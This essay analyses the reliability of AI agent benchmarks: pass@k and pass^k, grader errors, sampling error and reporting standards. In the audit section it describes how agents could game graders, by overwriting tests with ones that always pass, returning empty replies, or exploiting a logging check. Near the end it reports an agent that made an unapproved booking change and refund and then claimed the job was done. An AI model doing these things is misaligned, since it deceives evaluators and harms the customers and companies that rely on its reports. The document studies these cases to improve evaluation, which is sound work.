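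Li and colleagues re-examined 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed. In 81% of the failed runs, the agent had changed at least one record and ended the conversation normally. A grader that checked only for these two things would have raised the pass rate from 34% to as much as 87%. In 43% of the failed runs, the agent left behind an unwanted change, such as a duplicate record, so many of these failures would make extra work for someone.

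### TRIP-Bench's repeated runs

Shen and colleagues also ran their tasks repeatedly and plotted the results against the number of runs. They take the rise in pass@k as a sign of "non-trivial exploratory ability", the consistently low pass@1 as a sign of limited single-try reliability, and the flat average as a sign that the benchmark is stable.

The second reading is sound, but the main results already show it without repeated runs. The curve doesn't establish the first, because pass@k rises whenever some tasks have mixed results across runs. To show exploration, one would need to check whether the agent searched differently in the runs where it succeeded. Still, with this many constraints, a strict success within a few runs is unlikely to be luck.

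The flat average suggests that the benchmark has enough tasks to average out most of the noise, which is useful. As with the steady and erratic agents described earlier, the average doesn't show whether a model gets the same result when it repeats a task.

In the main results, GPT-5.2 scores 13% on the medium tasks under the strict rule and 55% under the loose rule, with one attempt at each task. For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest when every task has the same success rate, so GPT-5.2's strict pass@4 is at most 1 − 0.87^4, or 43%. Even with four attempts at each task and a perfect way to choose among them, its strict score would remain below its one-attempt loose score.

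The agent's 49% success rate on the easy tasks is compatible with a pass@4 from 49% to 93% and a pass^4 from 6% to 49%, depending on how much its results vary between attempts at the same task. A pass^k curve would help narrow these ranges.

### Twenty runs of each business task

Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of their 507 tasks. They report how many tasks each model never passed and how many it passed every time. The table gives the results for seven of the models. Its last two columns show the share of tasks each model passed at least once and the share it passed in all 20 runs.

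| Model | pass@1 | Never passed | Passed 1–19 times | Passed 20 times | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 67 | 358 | 82 | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 | 93.9% | 13.4% |
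| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 | 89.3% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 77 | 386 | 44 | 84.8% | 8.7% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are practically tied on pass@1, but GPT-5.4 solved 61 more tasks at least once, while Opus 5 solved 113 more tasks on every attempt. A company that wants to delegate certain kinds of request without checking the results would do better with Opus 5, provided it can find out which kinds the model handles reliably. GPT-5.4 would gain more from a good method for choosing among several attempts.

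On tasks with mixed results, each of the seven models succeeded between about half and two thirds of the time on average. The number of such tasks varied much more between models, from 129 for GPT-6 Astra to 415 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The results for the four OpenAI models suggest that accuracy and consistency don't always improve together. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, pass@1 rose by 19 points, and the number of tasks passed every time nearly tripled. GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 was seven points lower than GPT-5.4's, but the number of tasks it passed every time was 103 higher, and the number it failed every time was 102 higher. Li and colleagues ran the models at medium reasoning effort and limited each reply to 4,096 tokens, which may have put Astra at a disadvantage if it benefits more from longer reasoning.

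An agent that succeeds on 95% of its attempts at a task would succeed 20 times in a row only 36% of the time, so some of the mixed tasks are ones that a model handles quite well. The published pass^20 figures provide some evidence of this. For most models they are higher than those in the table, because Li and colleagues used the plug-in formula, (c/n)^k, which gives some credit to a task with 18 or 19 passes. They preferred it because the counting formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k passes and so provides little information about weaker models.

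For GPT-5.4, the plug-in formula gives 30.6% instead of 25.2%. A difference that large is possible only if at least 45 of its mixed tasks passed 18 or 19 times. Claude Opus 5's published figure of 47.53% is exactly 241 out of 507, so it seems to come from the counting formula, unlike the others. This makes Opus 5's lead over GPT-6 Astra look smaller than it is. The paper reports 47.5% against 46.9%, but using the counting formula for both gives 47.5% against 45.6%.

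As in τ-bench, some of the variation comes from the simulated customer's wording, so the agent isn't responsible for all of the inconsistency.

### Four attempts at repairing software

A similar contrast appears in a very different kind of work. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, inserted security flaws into 250 open-source software projects and asked agents to find and repair them. The agents didn't know what kind of flaw to look for, where it was or how many places it affected. An attempt passes only if the repaired program resists the prepared attacks and its normal functions still work:

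R = S × F

S is 1 if the repair blocks the attacks, and F is 1 if the existing functions pass their tests. All-or-nothing scoring suits this task. If a file server has the same flaw in five places and the agent repairs four, an attacker can still use the fifth. Switching off file downloads would stop the attack but defeat the purpose of the server.

Eleven agents made four attempts at each task. These are the counts for three of them.

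| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | Never passed | Passed 1–3 times | Passed 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 52 | 66 | 132 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 68 | 44 | 138 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 66 | 92 | 92 |

GPT-6 Astra leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by almost seven points when each has one attempt, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash overtakes it when each has four. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass^4 score of all 11 agents, passing 55.2% of tasks on all four attempts, compared with 52.8% for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on first-try success and pass@4.

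GPT-6 Astra was also the most consistent of the seven models in the ThinkingBox table, and its results hardly varied on the desktop tasks in *cua-speedrun*. These three tests use different tools, graders and subjects, so consistency seems to depend on the model as well as the tasks, though three tests are too few to be sure.

The 20 tasks that no agent passed aren't necessarily beyond current models. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, for example when a safety filter blocks a request that looks like hacking. A filter may well block the same task on every try, so an agent may never have been allowed to attempt some of the tasks it never passed. The agents also differed in which tasks they never passed. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and Astra passed 17 that Opus 5.5 never did.

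### An unchanged total can hide changes

Banerjee and colleagues ran their full set of 555 tasks three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score in every round, passing 464 tasks in the first and 480 in each of the other two. Between the second and third rounds, 30 tasks changed result. Since the totals were equal, 15 must have gone from a pass to a fail and 15 from a fail to a pass.

Gemini passed 434 tasks in all three rounds, for a pass^3 of 78.2%, compared with an average pass rate of 85.5% per round. The counts for the separate rounds imply that its pass@3 was between 89% and 95%. These gaps are small compared with those in the ThinkingBox results, partly because there were only three runs and partly because Gemini tended to fail the same tasks each time. If it had an 85.5% chance of passing each task in each round, its pass^3 would be only 63%.

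The main ranking uses only the first round, and the top eight systems are within three points of each other. Gemini's score rose by almost three points between the first round and the second, so the order of these systems could easily change in another round. Banerjee and colleagues did find that neighbouring systems traded places.

### Failures that repeat

Retries don't help when an agent makes the same mistake every time. *DMAIC-Bench*, a set of multi-stage data-analysis tasks, contains a clear case. It divides tasks into tiers labelled "go", "divert" and "stop", and an attempt passes only if every decision is correct. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3-Flash passed 54% of the 48 "go" tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% in all three. On the 18 "divert" tasks, it failed all 54 attempts.

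GLM-5.3-Flash's result is typical. Eleven of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on the "divert" tasks, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 11%, or two of the 18 tasks. An overall average would combine these tasks with the "go" tasks, where another attempt does help. The effect of tier on consistency also differed between models. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on "go" tasks than on "stop" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks.

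### Repeating a kind of task

Some benchmarks calculate pass^k over different versions of a task instead of repeated runs of the same one. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests agents on 33 types of task in ServiceNow, a platform for running IT support. Each type has ten versions that call for the same operation on different records. The benchmark's pass^10 is the share of types for which an agent got all ten versions right. It measures whether an agent can handle every request of a certain kind, which employers often want to know.

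Agents using a set of ready-made tools scored zero on this measure with all four models tested, even though they got at least one version right for 33% to 55% of the types. This gap can't be attributed to randomness alone, because an agent may fail one version on every run due to a problem the other versions don't have, such as a record with an unusual field.

The same study compared agents that type commands in a terminal with agents that click through web pages. Their overall success rates were similar, but with GPT-5.4, the terminal agent handled all ten versions of 45.5% of the task types, while the web agent did so for only 15.2%. With the two Claude models, the web agent was more consistent, so neither approach is more dependable in general. The terminal agent was fairly consistent at filling in forms and ordering from a catalogue, but it failed at least once on every task type that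 involved reading or computing a displayed value.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of easy questions, combines reruns with variants. It has 544 short questions in families of four. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test involves no tools or long tasks, so it measures language models rather than agents, but it helps check whether inconsistency is simply a result of difficulty.

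A model gets full marks for a family of related questions only if it answers consistently well across the questions and across repeated runs. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on the lenient family measure, family pass@4, but only 80.5% to 92.4% on the strict one, family pass^4. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

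If four independent answers each had a 97% chance of being right, all four would be right only 89% of the time. This explains some of this drop, but not where the errors occur. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols. Many of the remaining failures may therefore come from a weakness in reading images rather than a general tendency to make mistakes.

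The questions are also easy for people, but they are not typical easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but the resulting test will exaggerate how often models fail on simple questions in general. Rojas writes that the best model still gets roughly one in 13 easy questions wrong. It would be more accurate to say that the best model falls short on one in 13 families of questions that were chosen because models fail them.

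### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The next table puts three of the leading results side by side.

| Benchmark and agent | Runs per task | pass@1 | Passed at least once | Passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkingBox-Bench, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% |
| CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 85.5% | 89–95% | 78.2% |

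The similarity between the first two rows is a coincidence, because Opus 5 had 20 chances to pass each business task and Opus 5.5 had only four chances to repair each program. With four runs, Opus 5's 79.1% could only be lower and its 47.5% could only be higher, so the similarity doesn't show whether the two models are equally consistent.

Gemini had fewer runs in which to fail, and its tasks tend to require less, so the third row also doesn't show that it is the most dependable of the three. Only 235 of its 555 tasks require two or more specific actions, while the hotel-booking tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench take almost nine on average. CWE-bench requires an agent to find a flaw that nobody has described. A strict score of 85% on one set of tasks and 67% on another may reflect differences between the tasks more than differences between the agents.

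The evaluators also set the agents up differently. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used high reasoning effort and ran some of the models in their developers' own coding tools. Li and colleagues used medium effort and the same set-up for every model. GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 was 64.2% in the first study and 58.3% in the second, but because the set-ups differed, this is not evidence that it is better at security than at office work.

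Comparisons within a benchmark are much safer, because every agent has the same tasks, scoring rule and number of runs. Even then, an agent's gap between pass@k and pass^k depends on the scoring rule as well as on randomness. A stricter rule turns some reliable passes into occasional ones, as on task B in the invented example, so behaviour that looks consistent under a loose rule can look erratic under a stricter one.

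To separate the two effects, an evaluator has to score the same repeated runs under both rules, which requires the result of each check in each run. Banerjee and colleagues keep these results in CRM-Agent-Bench. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues have released all 4,400 attempts at their 100 public tasks, so others could re-score those attempts.

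## Errors in the checks and in the estimates

A benchmark score can be wrong because the grader makes mistakes, or because the evaluator used too few tasks or runs. Extra runs reduce sampling error but don't fix a faulty grader, and under pass@k they give the grader more chances to pass a bad output.

### How grading errors build up

Suppose a perfect agent attempts tasks with 25 hard constraints each, and each check independently fails a correct item 1% of the time. Under the strict rule, a run passes only if all 25 checks are correct, which has a probability of 0.99^25, or 77.8%, so 22% of perfect outputs fail. The same agent gets a partial-credit score of 99%, and 99.8% of its runs pass a rule that tolerates two violations.

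Wrong passes do the most damage to pass@k. If an agent never succeeds but the grader wrongly passes 2% of its runs, its pass@50 is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%.

| Measured score | Perfect agent, 22% of runs wrongly failed | Agent that never succeeds, 2% of runs wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 77.8% | 2% |
| pass@8 | 100% | 14.9% |
| pass@50 | 100% | 63.6% |
| pass^8 | 13.4% | 0% |

The table assumes the errors occur at random on each run, but many grading errors repeat. A check that requires one exact wording will reject the same good answer every time. If the checks wrongly failed the perfect agent on the same 22% of tasks in every run, its pass@8 and pass^8 would both be 77.8%, and it would look like a consistent agent that can't do some of the tasks.

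A strict rule gives some protection against wrong passes. If each check independently misses a violation 10% of the time, a run with one violation passes 10% of the time, but a run with three violations passes only 0.1% of the time. The bad outputs that pass are therefore mostly those with few violations, unless the grader has no check for the constraints they break.

Evaluators can allow for random errors in pass@1 if they know how common the errors are. Let FF be the probability that the grader fails a good run, and FP the probability that it passes a bad one. Then

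observed success rate = p × (1 − FF) + (1 − p) × FP

If a check fails 22% of correct attempts and passes 2% of incorrect ones, agents with true success rates of 60% and 50% score 47.6% and 40%. The errors lower both scores and shrink the difference between the agents from 10 percentage points to 7.6.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist covers task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested), outcome validity (a pass means that the agent did the task) and reporting quality. Seven of the ten had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion.

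The best-known fault is in τ-bench. In 38% of its original airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that only returns empty replies passes all of these tasks. It scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent using GPT-4o. Because it passes the same tasks on every run, its pass^k is also 38% at any k. GPT-4o's pass^k can't exceed its pass@1 of 35%, so the do-nothing agent would have scored higher on dependability too.

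Zhu and colleagues found other ways for agents to pass without doing the work. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes. A language-model judge in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, accepted an empty reply whenever the expected answer was "N/A".

These examples show what an agent could score by exploiting a flaw, not necessarily how much real agents gained from it. Some of the audit's other figures come from actual results. KernelBench tests graphics processor programs on random inputs, but it varied only the inputs' values, not their shapes or memory layouts. This overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, where incomplete tests passed enough wrong repairs to make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions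 incorrect.

Faults can also lower scores. OSWorld tests agents on desktop software. Of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser, 13 had broken because live websites had changed since the benchmark's release. These broken tasks lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

Some of these problems are easy to fix once someone looks for them. In CVE-Bench, agents attack vulnerable web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The grader only checked whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command where the database would log it but never execute it. This flaw had inflated the results by 32.5 points.

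### Impossible and ambiguous tasks

If the answer key is wrong, an agent fails even when it does the task properly. In one τ-bench retail task, the expected solution exchanged an item for the identical item, although the shop's policy requires a different option. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reported this and other errors and released a corrected version of the benchmark, τ-Bench Verified.

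The airline example from Cuadron and colleagues is less clear-cut. A customer's flight is late, and the answer key includes a $150 certificate. They call this a mistake, because the policy allows a certificate only after a change or cancellation and the customer wants neither. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, treats what seems to be the same clause as ambiguous. The clause says to offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling", which could mean that these steps are required or only that they usually come first.

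Cao audited the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench and found seven that depend on an unclear policy. Three models attempted each task four times. These are their passes on three of the seven tasks.

| Task | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27: compensation without a change or cancellation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 29: cancelling and rebooking a fare that allows no changes | 0 | 2 | 3 |
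| 45: upgrading the cabin so that the flight becomes changeable | 2 | 3 | 1 |

No agent passed task 27, because the agents read the clause strictly and the answer key was based on a lenient reading. Task 29 almost reverses the usual ranking. GPT-5, the strongest of the three models on the other 43 tasks, failed task 29 every time.

An ambiguous task can therefore look like a fixed inability if an agent always reads the policy the same way, or like inconsistency if its reading varies. Results varied 1.62 times as much between runs on the seven tasks as on the others. Leaving out the seven tasks raises GPT-5's score from 60.0% to 64.5% and the other two models' scores by less than a percentage point.

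Cao argues that difficulty can't explain this pattern, because harder tasks should lower the strongest model's score least. That is plausible, but there are only seven tasks, and a task could count as affected only if at least one run had failed, which by itself would lower the group's average slightly. The conflicting readings of the policy are better evidence than the scores.

The later τ³-bench release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven of Cao's. Sierra credits many of the revisions to an audit by Amazon and to outside contributors, including Anthropic. The fixes changed the customers' instructions or the expected actions, but not the policy. Tasks 32 and 45 both depend on the same unclear rule about upgrading first and changing the flight afterwards. The workaround is allowed in the revised task 32 but refused in the revised task 45. Cao would prefer one clarifying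 sentence in the policy, which would also cover any tasks Sierra adds later.

Princeton HAL lists faults in 24 of the original airline tasks, some of which ask for flights on dates already past. It also offers the other 26 as a separate benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Dropping the faulty tasks is quick, but a score based on 26 tasks has a larger sampling error.

Software benchmarks have similar problems. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes tasks whose tests expect an exact error message that the instructions never give, and others that put essential information behind a web link although the agent has no internet access. In the first kind of task, an agent that repairs the code correctly could still fail on every attempt, or pass occasionally when it happens to use the expected wording.

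Repeated runs help find such tasks. One failure is weak evidence, but if an agent would pass a task 10% of the time, the chance of 40 failures in a row is only 1.5%. This is why Yao and colleagues ran each retail task at least 40 times before deciding which ones to inspect. Using several models also helps, since one model may lack a particular skill. Suspicious successes are also worth checking. Zhu and colleagues suspected a shortcut in CVE-Bench when agents kept succeeding with one type of attack, and removing the shortcut cut success rates by 10%.

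When no agent passes a task, the run results alone can't show whether the task is broken or merely hard. Somebody has to read the task or show that a solution exists. Banerjee and colleagues check that each task in CRM-Agent-Bench has a reference solution that passes from a fresh start. This rules out impossible tasks, but not wrong or overly narrow answer keys, because the reference solution matches the key by design.

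Broken tasks also distort the gap between pass@k and pass^k. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, neither score can exceed 90%, and the gap shrinks by a tenth because those tasks contribute nothing to it. Ambiguous tasks tend to widen the gap because success then depends on how the task is interpreted.

### Language models as judges

Zhu and colleagues recommend testing a language-model judge before relying on it, for accuracy, for agreement with people and for consistency with itself.

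A judge's rate of agreement with people can be misleading. If 95% of replies are acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with a careful human 95% of the time but catches no bad replies. Evaluators should therefore report the two error rates, FF and FP, separately.

Banerjee and colleagues had people review only 108 of their judge's decisions. Even perfect agreement on all 108 would be consistent with an error rate as high as 2.7% at 95% confidence, which is enough to matter once errors build up over many checks or many runs. CRM-Agent-Bench limits the effect of such errors by using the judge only for the content of replies. Programs check the actions and the database, and the judge can't overrule them.

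A judge may also give different verdicts on the same output. An agent that writes an identical reply on every run then looks inconsistent, which raises its pass@k and lowers its pass^k. An evaluator can measure this by grading saved outputs several times, which costs much less than running the agent again. Taking a majority vote helps if the errors are random, but not if the judge makes the same mistake every time. With three independent verdicts, an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%.

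Graders that are ordinary programs can also be noisy. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to speed up scientific software and scores them by the share of running time saved. Scoring the same programs again moved a result by about 1.5 points, because timings vary. Results from fresh agent runs varied more, with standard deviations of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Tencent's Hy4-Preview. If the 1.5 points is also treated as a standard deviation, timing noise makes up about a third of the variance in Astra's results and an eighth in Hy4-Preview's. These shares are rough, since each agent had only three runs per task.

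### The sampling error of pass@1

Even with a perfect grader, a score depends on which tasks the benchmark contains and how the runs happened to go. Milletarì and Kundu show how the two combine. For a single task with success rate p, the observed share of passes in N runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. If the task is itself a random pick from a larger population, the share also varies because p differs between tasks, which adds Var(p). Averaging over M independent tasks divides the total by M:

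variance of the score = ( Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / N ) / M

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score.

In the earlier population, the agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, so Var(p) is 0.0675 and p(1 − p) is 0.16 for both groups. With 100 tasks, the standard errors in percentage points are as follows.

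| Runs per task | As an estimate for all such tasks | As an estimate for these 100 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| No limit | 2.6 | 0 |

The last column leaves out Var(p) because it treats the tasks as fixed. More runs can make an agent's score on a particular benchmark as precise as needed, but they can't reduce the uncertainty about other tasks below 2.6 points, because only 100 tasks were tried. With a budget of 400 runs, trying 400 tasks once each would give a standard error of 2.4 points instead of 3.3, but it wouldn't measure consistency.

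A common mistake is to count every run as a separate task. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, this gave a standard error of 2.5 points when the correct figure was 7.3. The standard error formula also assumes that the tasks are independent random draws, which is rarely quite true because designers choose tasks deliberately and many are variations on each other.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. A Qwen model that Milletarì and Kundu fine-tuned scored 53.4% on 104 booking tasks before fine-tuning and 62.7% afterwards, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. If the two sets of scores were independent, the 9.3-point difference would have a standard error of 4.8 points and would be inconclusive. Calculating the difference on each task and then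 averaging reduces the standard error to 1.1 points, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation for the improvement.

If a paper gives pass^2, readers can estimate the noise that comes from luck alone, because E[p(1 − p)] equals pass@1 minus pass^2. In the two-group population, that is 35% − 19%, or 0.16.

### What repeated runs of SWE-bench showed

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this noise by running 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. This is consistent with the formula, under which the standard deviation of a single pass through 500 fixed tasks is at most 2.2 points. For a benchmark of 50 tasks, the limit would be 7.1 points.

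Researchers often report improvements of two or three points from a single pass through the benchmark, which could easily be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

| Real improvement | Low noise (0.7 points) | Typical noise (1.5 points) | High noise (1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
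| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the noise, but it changed some of the scores. In the same harness, DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned for programming, solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2 did equally well at 0.2 and 0. A score reported without its temperature can therefore mislead readers by more than the usual difference between rival models.

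The same runs show how much retries could help. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In the other harness, the stronger Devstral-2 had 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures. Each task was run ten times, so these estimates are steadier than a pass@5 from five runs would be.

### Why pass@k is noisier when k is close to n

When an evaluator runs a task exactly k times, the runs form only one group of k, so the task's estimated pass@k is either 0 or 1. Each extra run adds more groups to average over. The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for 100 fixed tasks, each of which an agent passes 20% of the time. The errors are calculated with Milletarì and Kundu's exact formula. The true pass@4 is 59%.

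| Runs per task | Error in pass@1 | Error in pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Estimates of pass^4 for an agent that passes each task 80% of the time have errors as large as estimates of pass@4 for an agent that passes each task 20% of the time. Both estimates depend heavily on the rarer outcome, which is failure for the first agent and success for the second, and four runs may easily include no examples of it.

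An evaluator can also be too confident about a task that an agent never passes. The usual method puts the observed success rate into the formula for the standard error, which gives exactly zero when every run fails. To find out what eight straight failures really rule out, solve

(1 − p)^8 = 0.05

This gives p = 31%. An agent with that success rate would still fail eight times in a row about 5% of the time. The upper limit on the success rate is 53% after four straight failures and 14% after 20. The same limits apply in reverse when an agent passes every attempt, so eight successes in a row are compatible with a success rate as low as 69%.

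### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success rate. The method starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. After c passes in N runs, the estimate for task i is

m_i = (c + 1) / (N + 2)

A task with no passes in eight runs gets an estimate of 10% instead of zero, with a 95% upper limit of 28%. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates, and its uncertainty is

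σ² = [ m_1(1 − m_1) + … + m_M(1 − m_M) ] / [ M² (N + 3) ]

In the invented example with four passes on task A, two on B, one on C and none on D, the estimates are 5/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. They average 45.8%, with a σ of 8.2 points, compared with a plain average of 43.8%. The method always ranks agents in the same order as the plain average, so its benefit is the interval it gives. It also handles graded results, such as "correct", "partly correct" and "refused", by giving each a weight.

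Hariri and colleagues tested how many runs different scores need to produce a stable ranking of 11 models on competition mathematics. They ran each question 80 times and used the ranking by average score as the reference. On one contest, the Bayesian ranking settled after about 44 runs on average, and the best version of pass@k after about 70. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. On a third, even the ranking by average score hadn't reliably settled after 80 runs.

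This is good evidence against using pass@k to rank models by first-try success. It is weaker evidence against pass@k itself, because the reference ranking is based on an average. Pass@k measures something different, so its correct ranking can be different. On ThinkingBox-Bench, GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower pass@1 than Claude Opus 5 but a much higher pass@20, and the two rankings should differ no matter how many runs are used.

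Hariri and colleagues also recommend not declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. This rule is safe but strict. For two models with equal σ, 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.9σ apart, whereas a direct test of the difference needs a gap of 2.8σ, and comparing the models task by task may need less still. The intervals describe only the benchmark's questions, so they leave out the uncertainty about other tasks.

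Any method needs many runs to rank models whose success rates are close. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 runs per question, the ranking was correct 84% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200 runs per question.

### What a report needs to state

Readers can interpret a gap between pass@1 and pass@k only if the report gives the scoring rule, including any tolerance, threshold or gates. They also need both k and the number of runs, n, because a pass@4 estimated from four runs is much less precise than one estimated from 20. Bjarnason and colleagues note that papers too rarely report the number of runs. The report should also state the temperature, harness and reasoning effort.

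Excluding runs can change a result considerably. In *Accelerate Bench*, the provider's safety filters stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of 32 tasks. Liu and colleagues publish two scores for the model, 59.4% with those tasks counted as failures and 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. Either is defensible, because the first measures how often the product works for a user and the second better reflects the model's skill.

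Banerjee and colleagues exclude only infrastructure failures, not those the agent caused, and report the share of tasks that received a valid grade. Without such a rule, an evaluator who repeats runs that "went wrong" is partly measuring pass@k but reporting it as pass@1.

The benchmark version matters because task corrections change the scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 flaky or badly specified tasks. Since that release, a change in the first part of the version number means that evaluators must run the agents again, a change in the second means that they need only regrade the saved runs, and a change in the third means that the old results still stand. Zhu and colleagues also ask for simple baselines, and the score of an agent that does nothing is a good one to include.

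The most useful addition to the reported scores is the number of passes on each task. With these counts, anyone can recompute pass@k and pass^k for every k up to n, the number of attempts per task. They can also estimate the standard errors and compare two agents task by task. Evaluators should state whether their confidence intervals cover only the benchmark's own tasks or similar tasks in general.

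For the invented agent, such a report takes a few lines. Scoring was strict, with ten constraints per task and no violations allowed. The agent ran each task four times at temperature 1, and no runs were excluded. It passed task A four times, task B twice, task C once and task D never. Its pass@1 was 43.8%, with a standard error of 9.5 points for these four tasks. Its pass@4 was 75% and its pass^4 was 25%.

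## Turning several attempts into one reliable result

In the earlier example with 25 constraints, the agent had a 28% chance of meeting all of them in one run and a 93% chance of doing so at least once in eight runs. A user benefits from the extra runs only if failed runs do no lasting harm, the runs are affordable, and a selector can recognise a correct output. The selector, which picks the output to deliver when the benchmark's scoring isn't available, could be a program, another model or the user.

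### Undoing failures and paying for extra runs

A benchmark restores its database before every run, which erases any bad booking, but real bookings remain. Suppose the couple's agent books as it plans, and on its first run it pays $600 for a non-refundable hotel that brings the trip's total to $2,140. A second run might find a good trip for $1,900, but with the $600 already paid, the couple would have spent $2,500. If the agent spends money like this on every run, only the first run counts, and the couple's chance of a good trip is 28% whatever the agent's pass@8.

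Agents that serve customers can do similar damage. In the Microsoft blog post *ThinkingBox* (2026), Kundu and Milletarì describe a test in which a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager to approve the change first, but Qwen3.8-27B made it without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It also refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller that everything was done. A selector that relied on the agent's own report would have accepted the result.

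The simplest remedy is to separate planning from booking. The agent can draft eight itineraries using only searches, and pay for nothing until one passes every check. That isn't possible when the agent has to act to make progress, as when a telecom agent changes a customer's settings to find a fault. In that case, the check has to come before each action.

*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic for this purpose, a second model that judges each proposed action using only the information available to the agent at that point. If the critic rejects an action, the agent revises it before acting. Both the agent and the critic were trained on τ-bench's retail tasks. The table shows pass^4 for the trained agent with and without the critic.

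| Tasks | 4B agent | 4B agent with critic | 8B agent | 8B agent with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 16.5% | 9.6% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Telecom | 16.7% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| Telehealth | 30.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% |

The larger critic helped on airline and telecom tasks, but the telecom gain was three tasks out of 18. The smaller critic never raised pass^4 and usually lowered it. Checking every action makes sense when mistakes are permanent, but a critic that often misjudges actions can make an agent less reliable.

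Extra runs also cost money. Li and colleagues estimated the total cost of running each model 20 times on each of their 507 business tasks, including failed runs. The per-run figures are those totals divided by 10,140.

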